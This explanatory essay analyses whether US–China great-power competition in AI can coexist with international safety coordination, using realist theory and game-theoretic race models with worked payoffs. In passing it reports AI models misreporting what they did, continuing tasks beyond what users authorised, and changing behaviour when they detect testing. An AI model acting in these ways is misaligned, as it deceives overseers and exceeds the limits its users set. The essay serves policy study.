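# Great-power competition in AI and international safety coordination: can the two coexist?

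## What is the conflict between AI rivalry and joint safety work?

Great-power competition in AI is the contest between states, above all the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Safety coordination is joint or matched action by states to reduce the risks of the same technology. It can range from swapping test methods to signing a treaty that caps development. The two conflict because a state that wants to win has reasons to move fast and keep secrets, while joint safety work involves slowing down in places and sharing information with a rival. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that superpowers in such a contest can also reduce its dangers if they keep their goals modest.

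### Who competes, and for what

Companies build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and companies including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI in China. Both governments treat these models as national assets. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, and Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for all users after an export control order, which legally limits selling or renting technology to foreign buyers. Chinese authorities met the country's top technology firms to discuss restricting overseas access to China's best models, including some not yet released, according to the news report *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026).

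Other states have less influence but much at stake. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. Other countries also host efforts to build general, human-level AI. A 2020 survey found 72 research projects with that aim in 37 countries.

The economic case for leading in AI rests on a feedback loop. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering behind new AI models, better models speed up the development of the next ones, and the returns attract more investment in chips and data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that, once AI outperformed humans at most tasks, technological progress would become over ten times faster within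 five years.

The military case is more speculative. Armed forces already use narrow AI. The Pentagon's Project Maven, begun in 2017, uses it to identify people and objects in drone footage. Some analysts fear that a far more advanced system could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because even a very intelligent machine would struggle to beat some countermeasures. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly, or point out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and manufacturing.

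Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will compete with its rivals as if the prize were certain, even if it isn't.

Much of this argument concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Official texts from late 2026 may use the word more broadly. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence", so a "superintelligence dialogue" between them is about AI in general.

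### Which dangers cross borders

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they do not want. Developers train models partly by rewarding results, but the rewards only approximate what people want, so a capable system may find unintended ways to earn them. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes a good test result less reassuring. A superintelligent system that resisted correction could copy itself across the internet, far beyond the country that built it. Experts disagree about how likely this is to lead to human extinction, the extreme outcome. Smaller failures have already had effects abroad. In *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, 吕 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a recent run of security incidents at OpenAI, an American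 company, included unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

AI-aided cyberattack is a more immediate risk. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it rated the model as its first at the "critical" level of cyber capability. *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra* (吴, 2026), a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that OpenAI defines this level as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human guiding each step. OpenAI restricted access to some of these abilities. A developer can do this while a model runs on its own servers, but not once it releases the model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

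The worry about biological weapons is that AI would help a state, or a small group without state backing, invent a new one. A contagious pathogen would spread beyond the country where it was made.

Even ordinary AI could cause military accidents. Automated forces leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. The software may miss context that a person would grasp, an adversary may manipulate it, and a hidden cyberattack may lead one side into a confrontation before it knows its systems are compromised. Rendall and colleagues also observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Trump and Xi seem aware of at least some of these risks. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they agreed in November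 that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI.

The two governments have a stronger shared interest in preventing some of these four harms than others. Neither gains if a system escapes everyone's control, and neither wants a terrorist group to have a new pathogen. Cooperation on cyber and military AI is harder, because each government wants these capabilities for itself and mainly fears the other having them.

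### Three pressures, and how they collide

Governments compete because power is relative. Washington can see a Chinese advance as a loss even if no American is worse off, and Beijing can see an American advance the same way. Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and a firm in the same city may be as dangerous a rival as one across the Pacific. Both kinds of competition conflict with the need for common safeguards against the dangers described above. Countries need common safeguards because safety tests on American models do nothing about flaws in Chinese ones, and vice versa.

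Rendall and colleagues explain that competition tends to weaken safeguards because powerful AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A race therefore takes time and money from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint research harder. Even if most developers are careful, they will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide for everyone.

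For example, on 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). 吕 reported that the model had regressed on two measures in internal tests. It did not always accurately report what it had done. It also sometimes continued a task beyond what the user had authorised, and tried to use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

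Competitors did not wait to release new models. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cost the same as its predecessor and, according to the company, was at least 30% faster. On 23 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had ranked so high relative to frontier models before. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

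OpenAI had lost ground at home within hours and abroad within a month. The United States had not obviously lost any, though the true size of its lead was uncertain, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still ranked first on the same index with a score of 58. Commercial competition can therefore shift while the rivalry between states does not, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

Moonshot had deliberately limited its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so the episode was not a case of a careful American company being undercut by a reckless Chinese one. Delaying a release may also weaken a company's competitive position less than it seems to, because it keeps rivals from training their own models on the new model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model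 Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have become a growing group of customers for GPT-6 Astra because they want to extract its capabilities.

Still, OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would stop for the same faults. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had ended their Washington summit a few days earlier without a formal AI agreement. Each company applied its own standard and bore the consequences of its own caution.

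### Four rungs of coordination

Coordination can take four forms, including a formal agreement, which can be ranked by how much they require of a government.

1. Exchanging information. Officials or scientists tell each other about new threats and about ways of detecting dangerous abilities in models. Each side does what it likes with what it learns.
2. Common tests and incident warnings. Both sides examine models by methods they have agreed on, and alert each other when something goes badly wrong.
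3. Matched domestic rules. Each government makes and enforces its own law, but the laws are similar enough that neither country's companies gain much by skipping safety work.
4. Binding limits on development. States accept a cap or a pause on building the most capable models, together with verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it.

Even the lowest level of cooperation carries some risk, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan proposes judging each exchange by weighing how much it improves safety against how much it improves capability. By that standard, a country should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

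The main example on the second rung is the incident channel, a direct line that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

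The third level of cooperation, matched rules, needs no treaty. China already requires developers to register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks American regulators could learn from this system without copying the censorship it first served. His own proposal, "AI safety in parallel", stops slightly short of matched rules. Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would talk enough to know roughly where the other stands. Their rules may still converge if both governments judge the dangers alike. Otherwise, one country could end up strict and the other lax, and the strict country's companies would soon complain.

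The most ambitious proposals include a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI development, an international regulator, and a single international project similar to the 1940s plans for atomic energy. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the current US–China dialogue covers testing practices and incidents, and neither side has used it to promise slower development.

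The rungs are ordered by how much freedom a state gives up, but governments need not climb them in that order. For example, two countries could end up with similar laws even while calls on their hotline go unanswered.

### Structural limits and political conditions

The obstacles to closer cooperation on safety between the two powers may be structural or political. A structural limit follows from the international system or the technology, so it persists whoever governs and whatever they believe. A political condition depends on leaders, beliefs, domestic interests or institutions, and it can change when they do.

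Rendall and colleagues point to two possible obstacles to joint safety work. The first looks structural, because a government can regulate all the companies in its country to stop them from undercutting one another on safety, but no government has the authority to do the same for the United States and China. For the second, they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a China bent on reaching superintelligence first is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, part of the obstacle is a belief that better information or different advisers could change.

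The first of three questions that help to sort such cases is whether the obstacle would persist if leaders, beliefs or information changed. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A successor could think otherwise, and a bad enough accident could change Trump's mind, but in either case there would still be no world government.

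The lack of anyone to enforce agreements between states mainly hinders the more demanding forms of cooperation. A state that honours a cap on AI development may find that its rival has cheated and pulled ahead. Exchanging test methods carries little of this risk, because a state that gets nothing useful back can stop sending its own. Rivals can therefore still do a good deal of safety work together.

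Each side in the AI rivalry now knows little about the other's safeguards and will tend to assume the worst. Regular talks can correct some of this. Sheehan concedes that officials cannot take a rival's assurances on trust, but he says they can often tell from conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger.

Some obstacles fall in between, because they are structural but technology or institutions can weaken them. Verification is the main example. Goodwill does not let a state see inside a rival's data centres, and it would be rash for the state to stake its security on a promise. Better instruments and inspection rights could reduce how much it has to take on trust, though they would not remove the problem. Technology can also make verification harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, improved algorithms will let developers build superintelligence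 on widely available hardware, and a treaty that covered only the largest data centres would then miss those developers.

The questions call for judgement, since we can't observe how 2026 would have gone under other presidents. Political conditions can also be hard to change, because an industry that profits from a race can lobby one administration after another. Belief in a race can also help cause one. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may not be racing towards superintelligence at present, but may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold. American officials would then be responding to a real competitor, and a change of mind in Washington alone would no longer be enough to end the race.

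## Does the logic of rivalry force both sides to race?

No world government exists to hold the United States and China to an agreement. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, though they don't mean disorder. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), a central text of modern realism, Kenneth Waltz argued that under anarchy states must protect themselves because they can't count on anyone else to do it, and that this pressure makes very different governments behave alike. If so, a new president in Washington or a new leader in Beijing would change little about the AI race.

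It takes more than anarchy to explain why rivals turn down deals that would benefit them both. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended realism against scholars who thought institutions could get states to cooperate, and he relied mainly on the idea of relative gains. As Lieshout explains the argument, a state worries less about how much it gains than about whether its partner gains more, because its security depends on its relative capability. It will refuse or leave an arrangement that favours the partner, even one that brings it large gains.

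Suppose American and Chinese laboratories exchanged safety techniques, and this also made American models 2% more capable and Chinese models 5%. Both countries would be better off, but a realist would expect the US government to refuse because China would gain more. Sheehan's test for such exchanges weighs the gain in safety against the gain in capability, but does not account for how the capability gain is divided between the countries.

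The political scientist Snidal accepts that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but argues that they matter much less among several states, or when the two states are not already in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Frontier AI is close to a two-state contest, so how much relative gains obstruct cooperation depends largely on whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma.

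### The security dilemma

A state can start an arms race without wanting an advantage over anyone. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that many of the ways a state protects itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. The same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, which the Germans knew and the British often overlooked.

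Jervis contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, so the only good reason to leave is doubt that the others will stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Reassurance is therefore enough to solve a stag hunt but not to stop a player in a prisoner's dilemma from defecting.

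Jervis thinks the security dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of being exploited, of showing restraint when the other side does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could tolerate small upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, which had strong neighbours, claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics. Americans later had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could live with a temporary Soviet lead, and supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Disagreements about the AI race are often also about whether being a few months behind would be an inconvenience or a defeat.

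In Jervis's account, how severe the dilemma is depends on whether military technology gives attack the advantage over defence, and whether others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If defence is stronger and recognisable, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. The dilemma is worst when the technology favours the attacker and others can't tell whether a state means to use it for attack or defence.

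Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help hackers exploit them or engineers repair them, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an open question. Recognising what a rival's AI is for is a bigger problem. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are nearly impossible to tell apart. Software that manages a retailer's supply chain can manage an army's, and a drone that delivers parcels can be used in war. Jervis's distinction was slightly different, between defence and attack, but a suspicious rival has the same trouble with both.

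Part of this obstacle depends on political choices. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could make military AI recognisable to others by running it on distinct hardware or having it follow distinct safety protocols. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that most measures to protect a country's AI industry from attack add little to its ability to attack others. A government can therefore harden its data centres without making its rival much less safe.

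### What institutions and habits can change

Robert Keohane accepted many of realism's premises in *After Hegemony* (1984) but thought its pessimism about cooperation exaggerated. Institutions cannot force a great power to keep a promise, but they can help others find out sooner when it breaks one, and they can make future deals depend on present conduct. This gives states that expect to keep dealing with each other a selfish reason to keep their promises. Grieco replied that Keohane and like-minded scholars had misunderstood realism. A state may be sure that its partner will comply and still refuse the deal because the partner would gain more from it.

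In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Alexander Wendt argued that states learn whom to fear from how they have treated one another. Realists and institutionalists had both assumed that states' interests were fixed beforehand. Washington feared Soviet missiles more than British ones, although no world government restrained either country. On this view, anarchy permits rivalry but doesn't require it.

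Wendt's argument offers the most hope in the long run, but it is the least useful in the near term because enmity that built up over decades may take decades to fade, and dangerous AI systems could arrive first. Keohane's argument requires less change from the two governments, since they can remain rivals as long as each expects to need the other's cooperation again.

### From a race to the bottom to a choice of games

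These theories describe the pressure to race but don't weigh it against the danger of racing, which game theorists have tried to do. The first formal model was *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much effort to put into safety. More effort slows a team down but lowers the chance of disaster if that team wins. Teams put less effort into safety when they are more hostile to each other. Knowing more about a rival's progress can also make disaster more likely, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

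*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND think tank, models when countries would want to speed up. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a careful baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If one accelerates alone, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c from the extra danger.

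When both are careful, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates against a careful rival can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that acceleration pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 before subtracting the cost c. If c is below 1.8, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is above 1.8, mutual care becomes stable because neither country gains by abandoning it. But mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large c is, so each country still needs to believe that the other will be careful.

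Repeated dealings could make restraint easier to sustain. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, each player will defect at the end, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Players who don't know when the game will end can sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate. AI fits this case imperfectly, because AGI could arrive in any round and would end the game. Abraham and colleagues find that countries otherwise tempted to accelerate can cooperate more easily if AGI seems distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI seems near, the threat of retaliation is weaker because there may be no later round in which to retaliate. Retaliation also requires a country to notice that its rival has cheated.

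### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that describing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is wrong even on the assumptions of those who usually do so. They grant that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But they argue that the more decisive the advantage, the more a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states that want to survive should prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

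Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in steps, starting from payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept and revising them after each argument. The payoff numbers indicate only which outcomes a country prefers.

| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
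| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the second row include a machine that disobeys, a country that attacks first because it expects to lose, and a small group that uses an obedient system to seize power. A race would also undermine safety research. Much of that research consists of tests that show developers when to stop, and these help little if developers feel unable to stop. If AI development ran twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it.

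The third row reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain. Advanced AI might let a country dominate a rival that had only today's systems, but not a rival only a few months behind. Competitors could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive. A sudden burst of AI self-improvement might widen the lead, but would also raise the risk that nobody controlled the result.

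At this point racing alone is no better than joint restraint, so racing is no longer always the best choice. The fourth row turns the game into a proper trust dilemma by raising the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. This is the weakest step because it assumes that the two countries can make such measures work. A sceptic about cooperation would leave the value at 3.

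The table also makes racing alone look better than it is, because it counts the dangers of racing only when both countries race. A country racing alone could also lose control of its system. If the table included that danger, racing alone would rank below joint restraint, even without optimism about diplomacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, but they argue that no country is in that position, because a country's own restraint makes its opponent less likely to race.

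### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put these disagreements into one model. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Four quantities determine what they should do:

- The capability gap measures how far the frontrunner leads in computing power, research and resources.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
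- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the value of a safe win as its unit. If C is 3, the catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure the states are that superintelligence is possible and that greater capability will win the race.

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and still wins runs no risk of catastrophe. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys that disagree. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction.

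In the paper's appendix, a safe winner receives 1, a safe loser receives 1 − W, and both lose C in a catastrophe. If s is the probability that a state's approach is safe, then state i, facing state j, can expect

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

Here s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but makes a win less safe. If two states are equal and σ is 0.1, one that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time.

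Comparing the payoffs gives each state two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. The combinations produce four worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe looks so costly that both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
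- In Trust, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The appendix's formulas give the range of C that each world covers. For equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a joint pause becomes stable once C passes about 1.6, but pausing while the other state races makes sense only above about 8.9. Trust covers the wide range between these thresholds. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less certain to bring victory. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers both thresholds.

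A large lead can make a joint pause harder to keep. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. With W and σ unchanged, it would pause even against a racing rival once C passed about 1, but the laggard would keep racing against a paused rival until C passed about 3.7. The laggard has little to lose by racing, since it expects to be beaten anyway. If both governments put C at 2, equal states could keep a joint pause, but this unequal pair would end up in Subversion.

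### A worked example

A simpler example illustrates the arithmetic, though its assumptions and results differ from those of Roussel and colleagues. Two equal states choose whether to race. Each racer adds an independent 15% risk of a catastrophe in which both states lose C. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later. As before, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W.

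Each state can then expect:

- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − W) = 1 − W/2 if both pause;
- 0.85 − 0.15C if it races alone;
- 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C if it pauses while the other races;
- 0.7225(1 − W/2) − 0.2775C if both race, since the chance that neither project fails is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225.

A joint pause is stable if neither state would gain by breaking it:

1 − W/2 > 0.85 − 0.15C

0.15C > W/2 − 0.15

C > W/0.3 − 1.

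With W = 1, the threshold is 3.33 − 1, or about 2.33.

Pausing is the better choice even against a racer if

0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C > 0.7225(1 − W/2) − 0.2775C

0.1275C > 0.48875W − 0.1275

C > 3.833W − 1.

With W = 1, this threshold is about 2.83. If the loser keeps some of the benefits and W is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 1.33 and 1.68.

The payoffs for three values of C, with W = 1, show how the game changes:

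| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.30 | −0.19 | Prisoner's dilemma: both race |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.33 | Trust dilemma: each does what it expects the other to do |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −0.47 | Both pause |

All three rows assume anarchy, yet when C is 3 the pause holds without a court to enforce it. The lack of a world government constrains both states, but whether it leads to a race depends on how bad and how likely the two governments think a loss of control would be, and on how much they fear coming second. The likelihood matters a great deal. If the risk from racing is r instead of 15%, a joint pause is stable when C exceeds W/(2r) − 1. With W = 1, a government that puts the risk at 5% would keep the pause only if C were above 9, and one that puts it at 1% only if C were above 49.

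### Why the models disagree

In the worked example, pausing against a racer makes sense above a threshold of 2.83, compared with about 8.9 in the model from Roussel and colleagues. The thresholds differ mainly because a second racer adds more danger in the worked example, raising the risk from 15% to almost 28%. In the Roussel model, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a second racer adds little danger. Between equal states with σ at 0.1, the risk is about 12% if one races, because the careful state sometimes wins, and 15% if both do. In the RAND model, a second racer adds no danger, since the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do.

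Which assumption is better depends on whether the first superintelligence would prevent all later ones. If the losing country could still finish its own system and lose control of it, a second project would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might continue but leave that case to future work.

The models also differ on what a pause achieves. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. The contest then becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes a threshold that depends only on how bad doom is compared with winning. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing to China doesn't affect the threshold, because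 neither side loses to the other while both keep the pause. In the worked example, by contrast, a pause only postpones the contest, so the fear of losing later still counts. An agreement that only delays the race therefore has to overcome more suspicion than one that both sides expect to last.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleakest result, that both players race however large the catastrophe would be. A disaster would hurt both states whoever deployed the system, so the harm is the same whether a state goes first or second, and only the advantage of going first affects its choice. This reasoning assumes that somebody is bound to deploy. If the alternative to going first is that neither state deploys, holding back avoids the catastrophe, so a state has a reason not to go first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*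 (Root, 2026), another RAND study, suggests that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

People overlook the option of mutual restraint surprisingly easily. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line alone, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that the balance of advantage favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

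Even in Grieco's realist theory, states have reason to be cautious about an AI system that threatens to destroy them, because they want relative power in order to be secure. A state that cared only about its position relative to its rival would ignore a catastrophe that ruined both equally, since that position would not change.

### How well do the models fit real governments?

The models assume that both states know the cost C, but real governments have to guess it. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had also agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

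This evidence shows that concern had spread among researchers, voters and some officials. It shows much less about how Trump and Xi, who would have to order a pause, judged the risk. In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, for the sake of American leadership, which suggests he was less concerned. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

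The winner's advantage, W, is also a matter of perception. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI would do for its owner, because the promise attracts investment. Each exaggeration makes W look larger to a foreign government and makes that government more afraid to pause. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure, though the US government has little influence over this message compared with the companies.

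The two governments may also disagree about the danger. In the worked example with W = 1, suppose one government puts C at 3 and the other at 1. The worried government pauses whatever its rival does, and the other races, even though their countries are equally capable. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides perceive the same benefits and risks, and conclude that cooperation requires both to judge that the danger exceeds the prize. Talks between scientists and officials about evidence of loss of control could therefore change the payoffs each government perceives before anyone negotiates a limit.

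A state also doesn't make decisions as a single person would. An American president works to a four-year election cycle, and may have to defend the drawbacks of a pause long before anyone can see a benefit. Roussel and colleagues call these domestic contests nested games and leave them out of their calculations. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that leaders might also have a personal motive. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see moving fast as their only chance to live almost indefinitely, and accept a gamble that makes no sense for the country.

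A leader's good intentions are also not enough if the laggard sees restraint as an opportunity. How much this matters now depends on the size of the American lead, which is uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only three points below the top American model in October 2026, but released models are weak evidence of what each country's laboratories hold back. Reassurance might be enough if the two sides are near parity, but if the gap is wide, the laggard may need a reason to expect a share of the benefits, which amounts to lowering W.

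More players make a pause harder to keep. If the worked example had n equal states, each would have only a 1/n chance of winning after a joint pause, but a state that broke the pause alone would still win if nothing failed. With W = 1 and the same 15% risk, the threshold for a stable pause rises from 2.33 with two states to 3.44 with three and 4.33 with five. Snidal's point about relative gains suggests that more players can also make cooperation easier, since a state with several rivals has less reason to measure every deal against one of them. For a pause on superintelligence, the temptation to break away is probably the more serious problem, because a single defector can restart the race.

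In most of these models, states also have very coarse choices. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a government can race or stop, but it cannot continue under stricter safety rules. They suspect that this middle course would be rational in some narrow circumstances. Their thresholds therefore apply to binding limits on development. Even at values of C that would make a moratorium collapse, states can still share test methods or warn each other of accidents.

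## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

Most formal models of the race assume that both countries want to reach AGI or superintelligence first, but real governments may want different things from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, which also describe governments fairly well. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to disarm everyone else. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect the technology to be just as powerful but think its makers will lose control of it. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much of the work people do now without overturning the balance of power.

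A government that accepts the dominance doctrine has a strong reason to race for superintelligence. One that accepts the replacement doctrine will still compete for productivity, customers and better weapons, but it can tolerate coming second.

### What Washington means by winning

The dominance doctrine has had official support in Washington since at least November 2024, when the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. The commission advises Congress and cannot start such a programme itself.

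The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a broader goal than reaching superintelligence first. In its opening, quoted by Asia Times, the administration declares "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and benefit economically and militarily. An ecosystem presumably includes chips, models and the businesses that build on them, so a country could have the largest one without being the first to reach superintelligence.

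*White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan also addresses safety. *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, mentions model evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability (the study of how models work internally).

Trump talks about winning without defining it. In September 2026 he insisted that the United States was leading China "and all others" and would stay ahead. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to adopt his new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and gave regulators 60 days to work out its legal meaning, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

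The wish to stay ahead would probably outlast him. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a congressional hearing in June, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead. But the US government has not always acted as though being first would decide everything. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, and even let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

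### What Beijing says it wants

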